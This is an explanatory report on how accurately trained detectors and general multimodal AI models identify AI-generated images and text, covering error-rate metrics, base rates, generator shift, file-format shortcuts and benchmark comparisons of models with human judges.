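# Can AI systems reliably tell whether other AI systems produced an image, video or text?

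## What the question asks and how an answer is scored

A generator is an AI model that produces media, such as a picture from a written description, a video clip or an essay. The output of current generators often passes for a photograph, camera footage or human writing, and a field of research now studies how to tell them apart. Other AI systems now do much of this work. A teacher pastes an essay into a detection website, a picture editor runs a news photograph through a classifier, and someone who doubts a clip on social media uploads it to a chatbot and asks whether it is real. An AI judge is any AI system asked where a piece of media came from or how good it is.

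How accurate such judges are has no single answer. The request can mean several things, and so can "accurate".

### Four questions that sound alike

Most people who ask an AI system to judge a picture or text want to know whether AI made it, which is a yes-or-no question about its origin.

Identifying which model made an image, video or text is a different task, which researchers call attribution. A judge can correctly recognize something as AI-made but name the wrong model. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 general-purpose models on portraits. One model correctly flagged a face as AI-made but credited it to StyleGAN2, an older generator that had made none of the pictures. *EditTrack* (2025), a method for catching AI-edited images, first tests whether an editing model derived a suspicious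 image from a known original, and only then tries to name the editing model.

Researchers use the term "self-recognition" for a model's ability to tell whether it produced something itself. This is a form of attribution in which the judge is also the possible source. A model that answers the origin question well does not necessarily have this ability.

Whether AI made an item is a separate question from whether the item is good or true. Developers routinely use AI judges to grade the quality of AI output, which raises concerns about self-preference bias, a model's tendency to rate its own output higher than it deserves. A genuine photograph of one flood can circulate with a caption about another, and a perfect origin detector would correctly classify that photograph as real even though the caption is false. The reviewers who assembled *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026), a test set of 600 AI images and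 638 real photographs that had circulated online, had to separate fabricated pictures from authentic ones that carried false claims.

Accusing a person requires more evidence than a detector can provide. In *Who Wrote This?*, Schnell (2026) lists the steps between a detector's output and a charge of cheating: the text resembles machine prose, so a machine probably wrote it, so this student used the machine, so this student broke the rules. Each step needs its own evidence, and a detector can support the first two at most. For example, a student who uses a grammar tool that the course allows can set off the detector without breaking any rules.

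### The kinds of AI judge

A trained detector is a model built specifically to distinguish machine-made from human-made media. Developers train it on many items labeled as one or the other, and it learns features that separate the two groups, often traces that people cannot perceive. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists several, including the distribution of spatial frequencies in an image, the noise pattern of a camera sensor and the predictability of a text's wording. Some text tools apply a fixed statistical formula without this training, and people call those detectors too.

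General multimodal models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, take images or video as well as text. They are not built for forensics, and the user simply asks them whether an image is real. Kim and colleagues asked each model to decide whether an image was a real photograph or AI-generated, state its confidence from 0 to 100, and explain its answer in one short sentence. They first showed each model four solved examples, because their human volunteers had practised on the same four. A zero-shot test, which uses no solved examples or special training, is closer to what happens when someone uploads a picture to a chatbot.

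A chatbot with tools can do more than analyze the pixels or words. It can search the web for earlier copies of a picture, read the data attached to the file, or check for a watermark, a signal that the generator placed in the media for a matching tool to find. NIST treats the search for such recorded evidence as separate from analysis of the content. The distinction matters when researchers compare scores, because a correct answer based on a watermark is no evidence that the underlying model can detect anything odd about the picture.

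### From a score to a verdict

A trained detector produces a score, and a threshold turns that score into a verdict. The image detector in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of AI disclosures in social media feeds, scores each image between 0 and 1 and classifies everything from 0.5 upwards as AI-generated. Somebody has to choose the threshold, and it need not be 0.5. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) set a separate threshold for each text detector they tested, picking whichever gave the most correct answers on 300 human texts and 300 AI texts. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) instead sets its thresholds so that the detector flags only 1% of texts in a benchmark of human writing. On real web pages the false alarm rate was above 1%, and the false alarms clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates were causing them.

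A general multimodal model that answers "real" or "AI" does not expose such a score. It still behaves as if it applied a threshold, since some models answer "AI" on slight evidence and others hardly ever do.

Two rates measure how well a judge does. The detection rate is the share of AI-made items that it calls AI-made. The false positive rate is the share of human-made or camera-made items that it calls AI-made. Lowering the threshold for calling an item AI-made raises both rates, so neither means much alone. For example, a judge that calls every item AI-made has a detection rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 100%.

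Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on AI-made items and accuracy on real items. A judge that always answers "AI" scores 50% on it, the same as flipping a coin. With plain accuracy, a judge that always answers "real" would score 90% if nine in ten test images were real.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random AI-made item gets a higher "AI" score than a random real one; guessing gives 50%. The curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. A high AUC means that a good threshold exists, but the detector may not use it. NIST cites a 2022 evaluation on images from unfamiliar generators in which AUC reached 91% while accuracy never rose above 62%.

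Researchers who study human perception split performance in a similar way, and their formulas apply to machines without change. Write H for the detection rate and F for the false positive rate. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The quantity d′ ("d-prime") measures how well the judge sees the difference between the two groups, and it is zero for a judge that guesses. The quantity c, the criterion, measures which answer the judge leans towards. Zero is even-handed, a negative value is a lean towards "AI", and a positive value is a lean towards "real".

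Kim and colleagues tested models on 132 AI-made portraits and 66 real ones, and two of the results show why it is useful to report missed AI images and false positives separately. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 AI portraits but also labeled 15 of the 66 real photographs as AI, a false positive rate of 22.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol identified 115 of the 132 and mislabeled only one real photograph. Sol had the higher balanced accuracy, 92.8% to Fable's 88.6%.

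Kim and colleagues had to adjust Fable's perfect detection rate before computing d′, because z(100%) is infinite. The standard correction adds half an item to each count, which makes H 132.5/133 and F 15.5/67. The z-values are then 2.673 and −0.734, so d′ is 3.41 and c is −0.97. For Sol, the same steps give a d′ of 3.13 and a c of +0.44. The uncertainty ranges of the two d′ values overlap, so the test does not settle which model is better at telling real portraits from AI-made ones. The models differ in c, which measures their lean toward one answer. If the underlying scores of real and AI-made portraits follow bell curves of equal width, moving Fable's threshold to the neutral point would raise its balanced accuracy from 88.6% to about 96% without increasing d′.

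There is also a ceiling that no choice of threshold can break. Suppose a detector knew exactly how likely a human source and an AI source were to produce any given text, and that both sources were equally common. Schnell shows that even this ideal detector would err at a rate of

(1 − TV) / 2

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sources are. It is 0 when they produce the same texts with the same probabilities, and the detector can then only toss a coin. It is 1 when no text that one source could produce could ever come from the other. Error-free detection requires that second condition, which is a lot to ask of ordinary prose. The result does not make detection hopeless. The overlap may be small, and a longer text can contain more evidence than a short one. But where the overlap exists, better engineering cannot remove it.

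### When most alarms are false

Researchers often test AI judges on roughly equal numbers of AI-made and real items. The share of AI-made items, called the base rate, may be very different in the material a newsroom or school handles, and it can matter more than the quality of the judge.

Take 10,000 items of which 2% are AI-made, and a judge with a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%.

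| | AI-made items | Real items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge answers "AI" | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Judge answers "real" | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The judge raises 670 alarms, of which 180, or 27%, are right. Its balanced accuracy is 92.5%, which most people would call good, yet an item it flags is probably genuine. There are 49 real items for every AI-made one, so wrongly flagging 5% of the real items produces more alarms than catching 90% of the AI-made ones. If half of the 10,000 items were AI-made, the same judge would raise 4,500 correct alarms and 250 false ones, so 95% of its alarms would be right. Schnell runs the calculation for student essays, with a detector that is right 95% of the time on both AI-written and human-written essays. Its flags are correct 16% of the time when 1% of essays are AI-written and 95% of the time when half are.

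When a detector labels an essay "98% AI-generated", readers take the figure as the probability that AI wrote it. That probability depends on the base rate, the share of AI-written essays among those being checked, which a detector can't determine from a single essay. The figure might instead be a rescaled score, an estimate of the share of sentences that look machine-made, or something else.

So whether a judge is reliable depends on how its verdicts will be used. The judge in the table is useless by itself for a disciplinary hearing. For nine in ten of its alarms to be correct at that base rate, with the same detection rate, its false positive rate would have to drop from 5% to about 0.2%. But it may suit a moderator who wants a shortlist for human review, since it cuts 10,000 items to 670 and misses only 20 of the 200 the moderator is looking for.

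Someone who only wants to know how much AI-made material there is can do better still. With both error rates known, the true share is

(share flagged − F) / (H − F)

which here is (6.7% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or exactly 2%. A judge that is wrong about most of the individuals it flags can count the population correctly. The catch is that the error rates have to be right for the material in hand. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, one detector's measured detection rate on fully AI-generated English text was 0.899 or 0.725 depending on which rows of test data the researchers kept, and that choice alone moves the estimated share by roughly 20%.

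When AI-made items are rare, a judge's bias toward one answer also does more harm than a balanced test would suggest. If Fable and Sol kept their portrait-test error rates on the same 10,000 items, Fable would raise about 2,200 false alarms and 200 correct ones, so only 8% of its alarms would be right. About 54% of Sol's alarms would be right, though that estimate depends on one misjudged photograph out of 66.

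### Media that are only partly AI-made

All of these measures require each item to be classed as either AI-made or not, but many items mix human and AI work. A photographer might remove a passer-by and let software fill the gap, leaving most of the picture real. One writer might ask a chatbot to fix the grammar of a finished essay, another might write every sentence from an AI outline, and a third might supply the argument and completely rewrite a chatbot's draft. Someone has to decide which of these cases to label "AI" before counting a judge's errors. Schnell points out that a detector can be very accurate under a labelling rule that has little to do with what its user wants to know.

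The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that providers of AI generators must mark their output in machine-readable form. This duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market. AI that merely assists with "standard editing" is exempt. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's digest of the Commission's guidelines, the exemption covers grammar correction, minor polishing and noise reduction, but not rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning, or inserting or removing objects or people. The guidelines are not binding, but they give a fair idea of where many people would draw the line between AI-assisted editing and AI generation.

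Text detectors have handled that boundary poorly. Saha and Feizi took 300 human texts written before language models were in wide use and had five models polish them, with changes ranging from "extremely minor" to major. GLTR, a statistical detector, flagged about 7% of the untouched originals and 41% of the versions with extremely minor changes by GPT-4o. After equally slight edits by the older Llama 2, the commercial detectors ZeroGPT, Pangram and GPTZero flagged 32%, 43% and 65% of the texts. Flagging rates also rose little with the amount of AI involvement. One detector flagged 48% of texts with minor polishing and 52% of those with major polishing. These results are for detectors from early 2025. General-purpose models asked to judge a text can make the same mistake. In *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025), GPT-4o wrongly labeled about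 5% of human articles as AI-generated after another model had polished a tenth of the text, and Claude 4 Sonnet's accuracy fell by almost 50% on articles polished by that same model.

Whether a detector is wrong to flag an essay lightly polished with AI depends on the rule being enforced. A teacher who bans every use of AI would consider the flag correct. Saha and Feizi recommend graded labels instead of a yes-or-no verdict, and some commercial detectors now offer a "mixed" category. However, this category can lead to more false positives. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports tests of GPTZero and Pangram on application essays written before ChatGPT's release, and so almost certainly by humans. Both detectors rarely labelled these essays "AI", but GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels as AI use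 and accepted less confident verdicts.

Edited photographs raise a similar problem, because an edit that alters few pixels, such as deleting one person from a crowd, may change the whole meaning of the picture. The detector in *Unspectacular Feed* did better on fully generated images than on 100 photographs with AI edits, and its single score per image did not show where an edit might be. Benchmarks can also understate the difficulty. For the social media and shopping images in *MIRAGE* (2025), three annotators marked each picture as real, AI-generated or uncertain, and the researchers kept only those on which all three agreed. This makes the labels trustworthy, but it removes many of the pictures on which people are most likely to want a second opinion.

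## Detectors trained for the job, and why new generators defeat them

A trained image detector learns from two piles of labeled pictures, camera photographs and generator output. Software turns each picture into a list of numbers, called features, that describe its properties. A classifier then learns to combine the features into a score. In the simplest design the score is a weighted sum,

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

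where the x's are the features, the w's are their weights and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights and the constant until AI images score high and real ones score low. In many detectors a neural network learns the features too. In either case, training rewards any difference between the two piles, including differences that have nothing to do with AI, and most of the failures described below follow from this.

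Detectors rely on three main kinds of signal. The oldest is a faint trace in the pixels. Many generators build a small picture and enlarge it, which leaves regular patterns between neighboring pixels or in the image's spatial frequencies. CNNSpot (2020) is an ordinary image-recognition network that learned such traces from images made by ProGAN, an early generator. NPR (2024) looks for them in the differences between neighboring pixels.

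A detector can instead use features from a large vision model trained for another purpose. UnivFD (2023) passes each picture through CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, and trains only a simple classifier on its output. CLIP's internal settings do not change, so the detector is less able to memorize the quirks of one generator.

The third kind of signal is a visible mistake, such as a six-fingered hand, unreadable lettering or shadows that point in different directions. A person can check for these mistakes, but a good generator may not make any.

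### Generator shift

Suppose a developer trains a detector to distinguish real photographs from images made by a single generator, A. All of A's images carry the same pixel pattern, which separates them from the photographs almost perfectly, so the detector learns to rely on nearly nothing else. Images from a new generator, B, with a different design, carry a different pattern, so the detector classifies them as real. Researchers call this change in the source of the images generator shift. The typical error is a missed AI image, and the false positive rate on photographs may not change at all.

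*Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025) reports that NPR, a detector trained on ProGAN images, was 99.9% accurate on ProGAN images but only 55.4% accurate on images from R3GAN, a newer generator of the same family. Its average precision on R3GAN, which measures how well the scores rank AI images above real ones, was still 86.6%. A better threshold would therefore have caught more of the R3GAN images, but finding that threshold takes labeled R3GAN images. On one set of face swaps, accuracy and average precision were both close to 50%, so no threshold would have helped.

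Detectors do even worse when a new generator belongs to a different family from the one they were trained on. ProGAN is a GAN (generative adversarial network), the leading type of image generator before diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps. According to scores compiled in *Methods and Trends in Detecting AI-Generated Images* (2025), CNNSpot, which learned from ProGAN images, had an average precision of 98% on StyleGAN, another GAN, but 68% on OpenAI's DALL-E. UnivFD also learned from ProGAN images, but with borrowed features it reached 97% on DALL-E. That approach worked for a few years. But when Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?*, ran UnivFD on eight collections of images from recent generators, its AUC averaged 43.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

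Different test sets often contain different photographs as well as different generators, so a drop in detector performance between them may not be entirely due to the generator. *REALIS* (2026), an image collection built to study detection, avoids this problem by using the same real images for every comparison. Averaged over the detectors tested, AUC was about 86% on the ordinary test generators and about 75% on a harder group.

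A developer may not notice before release that a detector does worse on new generators. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of adapting one vision model to detection. On held-out images from the training collection, all four versions had an AUC between 99.4% and 99.9%. On images from generators absent from training, the AUC ranged from 95.0% to 99.7%, and the version with the best held-out score, which developers would usually pick, did worst.

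Developers can retrain a detector whenever a new generator appears, and *Fleet* (2026) proposes a way to adapt the detector from only a few example images. But developers still have to know that the generator exists and obtain its output.

### Sixteen public detectors, used as released

Most people who use a detector download it and run it unchanged. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How well are open sourced AI-generated image detection models out-of-the-box*, tested 16 methods this way, in 23 trained versions. They ran the detectors on samples from 12 test collections, which contain about 2.6 million images from 291 generators. The best method, Community-Forensics, averaged 75.0% accuracy according to the abstract and 78.0% in the results table, which leaves out two of that method's versions. CNNSpot came last with 37.5%.

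An accuracy of 37.5% would be worse than chance on an even mix of real and AI images, but the test collections were probably not all evenly mixed. Ren and colleagues describe their samples as balanced, yet one detector, SAFE, scored 99.8% on one collection and 3.2% on another. To score 3.2% on an even mix, it would have had to misclassify nearly every image of both kinds. More likely, some collections consist almost entirely of AI images. Accuracy on those is close to a detection rate, so a very low score means that the detector called nearly everything real, which is what generator shift would produce.

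The results by generator are consistent with that explanation. Averaged over all detectors, accuracy was 87% on ProGAN and 73% on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an early diffusion model. It was 31% on DALL-E 3, 24% on Midjourney v7, 21% on Flux Dev and 18% on Adobe's Firefly v4. Average accuracy fell from about 79% for generators released in 2020 and 2021 to about 38% for those released in 2024. A few detectors remained nearly perfect on many recent generators, while others missed almost everything.

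Ren and colleagues conclude that training data matters more than a detector's design. Their best evidence comes from testing three versions of the detector AIDE that differ only in training images. On one collection of recent generators, the best and worst versions were about 50 percentage points apart. But their figures for another detector, DRCT, suggest the opposite. Swapping its training images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to 2.0 changed its accuracy on a diffusion collection by less than 4 points, while swapping its underlying vision model changed it by 27 to 29. This is a weak test of training data because the two Stable Diffusion versions are closely related. It is still good evidence that the choice of vision model matters, and results from the strongest detectors of 2026 support that conclusion.

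Ren and colleagues fixed every threshold at 0.5, which makes public detectors look less accurate than they could be. Some detectors had an AUC above 80% on a collection where their accuracy was below 50%. The researchers also describe their results as a snapshot of mid-2024, and they tested no closed commercial products, which may do better or worse.

### Learning the file format instead

A detector can also get a high score without recognizing generated images. Photographs usually circulate as JPEGs, which discard fine detail to save space and leave faint compression marks. Researchers usually save generator output as PNGs, which discard nothing. In a widely used training set from the GenImage collection, every real image is a JPEG and every AI image is a PNG, so a classifier can separate them perfectly by looking for compression marks.

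Xu and colleagues designed a test that separates file format from authenticity. They took 150 real and 150 AI images from each of 24 collections and made four versions of each image: untouched, saved as JPEG, saved as WebP (another compressed format), and put through a simulation of three rounds of reposting on social platforms. Pairing each version of the real images with each version of the AI images gives 16 combinations. A detector that responds only to signs of generation should do about equally well when the real and AI images swap formats.

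Averaged over the 16 combinations, NPR had an AUC of 48.6% and UnivFD 49.7%, which is no better than guessing. Both were already weak on the complete, unaltered collections, where they averaged about 60% and 55%, so these figures alone do not show how much the file format mattered. A more direct measure is how much the AUC changed when the real and AI images swapped formats. For NPR, the change averaged 35.7 points. In its worst combination, NPR had an AUC of 13.2%, so it gave the real image the higher "AI" score in about 87% of pairs. Newer detectors were affected too. The AUC of GAPL, published in 2026, changed by 26.4 points and was 45.7% at worst. Of the ten trained detectors, only two changed by less than 5 points.

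The researchers showed how the fault arises by training their own detectors. They fine-tuned a large vision model, or continued its training on new examples, using the GenImage set just described. When they trained it on crops at the original resolution, which kept the compression marks, it had an AUC of 98.5% on GenImage's test images but flagged only 1.2% of AI images saved as JPEG. When they trained the same model on whole images resized to a standard size, which destroys the marks, it flagged 51.9% of the AI images saved as JPEG.

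Saving the AI-generated training images with the same JPEG settings as the real ones helps only partly. It cut the effect of swapping formats roughly in half for a simple classifier on frozen features, but only from 44.6 to 35.2 points for the fine-tuned model. The shortcut also inflates published scores, because 8 of the 24 public collections have the same split, in which most photographs are JPEGs and most AI images are not.

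### Images that people have resent or re-photographed

A picture has often passed through several apps before someone doubts it, and each may have shrunk and recompressed it. Sometimes the only available copy is a photograph of a screen. RRDataset (2025) contains original images, images sent through online platforms, and recaptured images, which someone has photographed again.

Xu and colleagues ran current detectors on RRDataset. B-Free, a detector from 2025, averaged an AUC of 95.9% on seven standard benchmarks and 73.4% on RRDataset. PROBE, from 2026, fell from 98.7% to 76.5%. The strongest of the earlier detectors, SimplicityPrevails, fell less, from 97.6% to 91.3%. The RRDataset scores pool its three conditions, and its pictures differ from those in the benchmarks, so resending and re-photographing may not explain the whole drop.

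*REALIS* isolates the effect of damage by testing detectors on clean images and distorted copies of the same images. AUC fell from 87% to 65% for detectors fine-tuned on its own training images, from 72% to 54% for off-the-shelf detectors, and from 73% to 59% for general multimodal models asked zero-shot. This is probably because compression and resizing erase the fine pixel patterns that many detectors depend on. It is therefore better to test the original file, if it is available, than a screenshot.

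### Detectors that explain their verdicts

A detector that outputs only a score gives a picture editor no reasons to check. Some researchers therefore fine-tune a multimodal model on images paired with a verdict and a written explanation, so that it learns to produce both. Other AI models write most of the explanations, because writing them by hand for tens of thousands of images would be expensive.

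To train the detector FakeVLM, described in *Spot the Fake*, Wen, Ye and colleagues collected more than 100,000 images and had three open multimodal models describe each one. They told the models whether each image was real or AI-generated, then asked for the flaws in the AI images and for reasons the real ones were plausible as photographs. One of the three models then merged the descriptions of each image into a single explanation. Trained on these images and explanations, FakeVLM scored 98.6% on test images from the same collection and 84.3% on LOKI, a separate benchmark on which people scored 80.1%.

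Wen and colleagues split their collection at random, so the same generators appear in the training and test data, and the 98.6% does not show how well the detector handles new generators. Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested FakeVLM on 14 generators that were absent from their own detector's training data and measured a mean AUC of 51.0%. FakeVLM scored 83.1% on GigaGAN, an older type of generator, but 36.6% on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2. FakeVLM competes with their own system, but they used its public version and ran the other detectors on the same images. SIDA, another multimodal detector that explains its verdicts, averaged 86.3% in that test, so FakeVLM's poor result does not extend to all detectors of this kind.

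In *AIGI-Holmes*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues took more care over the explanations used for training. Four large multimodal models wrote explanations and graded one another's work, and the team kept only those with the best combined grades. People then suggested corrections to about 2,000 of the trained detector's answers, another language model rewrote the answers, and the team trained the detector further to prefer the corrected versions. The final verdict also includes scores from two conventional detection components, one using CLIP features and one using NPR's pixel differences.

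It averaged 99.2% accuracy on ten generators absent from its training, and at least 95.9% after compression, blurring or shrinking. NPR, retrained on the same images, fell from 84.0% to 52.2% under JPEG compression. The newest of the ten generators were models such as FLUX, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Janus-Pro, so the 99.2% is not evidence about the generators of 2026. Most of the detector's improvement over a plain fine-tuned multimodal model came from conventional training of its visual components, which raised accuracy from 90.1% to 97.2%. Learning from the corrected explanations then added 0.4 points.

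These explanations may also differ from the model's real reasons for its verdict. A model trained on explanations written by models that already knew the answer is learning to justify a label. Zhou and colleagues themselves warn that such training can teach a model to repeat explanation templates without understanding the flaw. An explanation is still useful when readers can check it, for example by counting the fingers on a hand said to have six, but a remark about "unnaturally smooth texture" is harder to check.

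### The best results on 2026 generators

Giakoumoglou and colleagues train detection and explanation separately in their own detector, FOX. They first adapt DINOv3, a vision model that learned from images alone, using real and AI-generated images without any text. They then lock the detector and train a language model to explain its verdicts, which the language model cannot change. FOX averaged an AUC of 97.4% on the same 14 generators, including 90.7% on GPT-Image-2. When they trained detection and explanation together, the average was 93.4%.

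Xu and colleagues' method, SaySee, requires no detector training. It uses a vision-language model, which places pictures and sentences in a shared numerical space. Subtracting the position of "a real image" from that of "an AI-generated image" gives a direction, and SaySee scores a picture by how far it lies along that direction. With CLIP, this is barely better than chance, with an AUC of 55.7%. With Perception Encoder, a model released in April 2025, the same two phrases reach 95.7%. A plausible explanation is that newer models were trained on many more AI images, often with captions that identified them as such. The full method averages over many pairs of phrases and uses measurements on real images to correct for file format and type of picture.

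The table shows mean AUC by the generator's release date. SimplicityPrevails, a simple classifier that uses frozen DINOv3 features, was the best earlier detector in the comparison. The two SaySee columns show results with different vision-language models.

| Generator released | SimplicityPrevails | SaySee with Perception Encoder | SaySee with MoE-ViE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 or earlier | 99.2% | 99.3% | 99.8% |
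| 2024 | 94.4% | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| Second half of 2025 | 88.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| 2026 | 78.8% | 92.4% | 95.0% |

Scores fall in every column, so generator shift still affects detection, but the drop is much smaller for SaySee. The Perception Encoder results in the last two rows cannot come from memory of particular generators, because those generators were released after the model. The 2026 row covers only five generators, and the figures come from SaySee's developers.

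In *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Cai, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on frozen MoE-ViE features, setting its starting weights from the phrases "AI generated" and "a real photo" instead of at random. With this change, balanced accuracy on nine sets of images from online sources rose from 81.4% to 98.5%. The NPR detector scored 56.5% on the same sets.

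*DetectZoo* (2026) re-ran 15 published detectors and found that all of them performed much worse on Chameleon, a collection of highly realistic AI images, and that many were close to guessing. SaySee with MoE-ViE has an AUC of 99.5% on Chameleon, which is a large advance. The older detectors therefore failed there because of their methods, and their failures are not evidence of a mathematical limit on detection.

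The verdicts are less impressive than the AUC figures. At its fixed threshold, SaySee with MoE-ViE detected 76.5% of AI images and wrongly flagged 1.5% of real ones on the eight collections of recent generators. At those rates, if 2% of 10,000 images were AI-made, it would flag 153 of the 200 AI images and 147 of the 9,800 real ones, so about half of the flagged images would be real.

SaySee also does poorly on images that are mostly text. In a collection of mostly text layouts from GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2, it flagged only 17.8% of the AI images. The collection's creators had processed and enlarged half of these, but SaySee also missed 72% of the original files. In another collection, it missed no more than 4% of GPT Image 2's pictures, so the generator is not the main difficulty. A detector that catches nearly every fake photograph from a generator may still miss a fabricated notice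 or document from the same generator.

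## Still images: what general multimodal models can see

People who doubt a picture are more likely to upload it to a chatbot than to download a trained detector. Kim and colleagues measured how accurately the general multimodal models behind chatbots classify faces as real or AI-generated. An earlier study gave 1,667 adults the same pictures and task, so readers can compare the models' scores directly with people's.

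### Nineteen models, 198 portraits

The image set started with 70 photographs of faces from a public collection. Two generators, ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, each wrote a description of every photograph and then made a new portrait from that description. Four faces supplied the practice images. The other 66, each with one photograph and two AI portraits, make up the 198 test portraits.

The adults, aged 20 to 69, each judged 20 portraits, half of them real, after four practice images with the answers shown. The models judged all 198 portraits, one at a time, after the same four examples. People averaged 85%, but accuracy fell with age, from 88.5% for people in their twenties to 80.5% for those in their forties and 65.9% for those in their sixties.

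Kim and colleagues tested 14 models in June 2026, and none did better than the younger adults. The best two, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, reached a balanced accuracy of 87.1%, statistically level with people in their twenties and thirties. Four weeks later the researchers added five newly released models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Sol scored 92.8%, with an uncertainty range of 89.8% to 95.8%, entirely above the average for people in their twenties. Fable caught every AI portrait but only matched those people, at 88.6%, because it labelled some real photographs as AI-generated.

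A model's price and general reputation predicted its score poorly. Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship in the June group, scored 64.0%, which was lower than people in their sixties and 22.7 points lower than the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6. With more reasoning, Sol improved slightly. At its highest effort setting, it scored 94.3% and did not flag any real photographs as AI-generated, but this was a gain of only three more correct answers.

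The July result may somewhat overstate what the models can do, because some of them may have trained on the portraits. The study's website had displayed the portraits publicly since August 2025, and the real photographs had been online for years. Such training would inflate the models' scores and so weaken the July conclusion that the best models have overtaken people. Kim and colleagues say that inflated scores would strengthen their main conclusion, but that would be true only if they had concluded that models fall short of people.

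### Thresholds, and what they do to 1,000 images

People of every age showed little bias towards either answer (criterion c near zero), though older people were worse at telling AI portraits from real ones. The models' values of c ranged from −1.10 to +1.45. At one end, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 96.2% of the AI portraits but accepted only 31.8% of the real ones. At the other, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick accepted 98.5% of the real portraits but caught only about 18% of the AI ones.

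Suppose a picture desk receives 1,000 portraits, 100 of them AI-made, and each judge makes errors at the same rates as in the test. The last row uses the average for all 1,667 adults.

| Judge | AI portraits flagged | AI portraits missed | Real portraits flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | 0 | 204 | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87 | 13 | 14 | 86% |
| Adults of all ages | 85 | 15 | 129 | 40% |

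Fable flags about 304 portraits as AI-made, and two thirds of those flags are wrong. Sol flags about 101, and most of those are right. But Fable is more reliable when it labels a portrait real, since none of the 696 it labels that way is AI-made, compared with 13 of Sol's 899. An editor who wants to be sure that nothing fake gets through might reasonably prefer Fable and pay people to check the 304 it flags.

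Sol's 86% is uncertain because it depends on a false positive rate estimated from one misjudged photograph. The 95% range for that rate is about 0.3% to 8%. If the true rate were 8%, only about 55% of Sol's alarms would be right.

### Repeated questions, stated confidence and stated reasons

Kim and colleagues ran the whole test five more times, with different practice images each time. On average across the 19 models, the answer changed at least once for 25.7% of the portraits. Fable was the most consistent, at 11.4%.

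Some of this variation is noise. GPT-5.5 changed 9.1% of its answers when the researchers repeated an identical request, and changing the examples raised that only to 11.4%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share rose from 1.5% to 6.8%, so the examples clearly affected its answers.

The repeats also nearly erase the gap in accuracy between the two leaders, which was mostly an accident of which four examples came first. Sol averaged 92.1% over the five new passes, though it fell to 84.5% in one of them. Fable averaged 91.9%, and its earlier 88.6% came from its worst pass. If Fable caught every AI portrait in the new passes too, its false positive rate in them averaged about 16%. At that rate, the picture desk would get about 246 alarms from Fable, of which 41% would be right. Fable would still raise far more false alarms than Sol.

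In June, most models' stated confidence was higher than their accuracy. Llama 4 Maverick's confidence averaged 87.5%, but its accuracy was 58.3%. In July, Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. This is an improvement, but confidence helps a user spot wrong answers only if it is lower on those answers. Sol's was only 8.5 points lower on wrong answers than on right ones, and the largest difference for any model was 12.4 points.

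The reasons models give are less useful than they look, because a model that answers "AI" tends to describe the skin as too smooth whether or not the face is real. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, sorted 3,738 of the one-sentence explanations by the clues they mentioned, without knowing which answers were correct. Nearly half mentioned skin or surfaces that were too smooth. Models that gave this reason were right 24.4 percentage points more often than average when the portrait was AI-made, but 77.6 points less often when it was real.

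A fairer test compares answers that gave the same verdict. Among "AI" verdicts, answers that mentioned over-smoothness were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those that did not, so the clue is somewhat informative. Among "real" verdicts, answers that described the picture as natural or realistic were right 3.5 points more often, give or take 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

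People are not much better than the models at explaining their judgments. Of the nine visual clues on their checklist, only skin and fabric texture was associated with higher accuracy, by 3.8 points. But 49% of them said they relied on a feeling, which almost never appeared in the models' explanations. The comparison is a little unfair, because people had a box to tick for it, while the models were instructed to act as careful forensic evaluators.

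### Photographs of damaged goods

Portraits are a narrow test, since a dispute over a refund or an insurance claim is more likely to depend on a photograph of something like a cracked screen. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, collected 200 real photographs of this sort in ten categories, including spoiled food, car damage, deliveries and receipts. GPT-4o described each photograph, and six generators each made one picture from each description. The researchers kept all 1,200 AI images rather than picking out the best. They showed 20 images each to 136 people without forensic training, and all 1,400 images to four models, zero-shot.

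The four models made no mistakes in 800 decisions about real photographs, but they caught only between 32% and 58% of the AI images. Their success on AI images depended almost entirely on the generator. On average, they caught 97.6% of the images from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus and 5.9% of those from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. Older trained detectors did even worse, and UnivFD flagged none of the 1,200 AI images.

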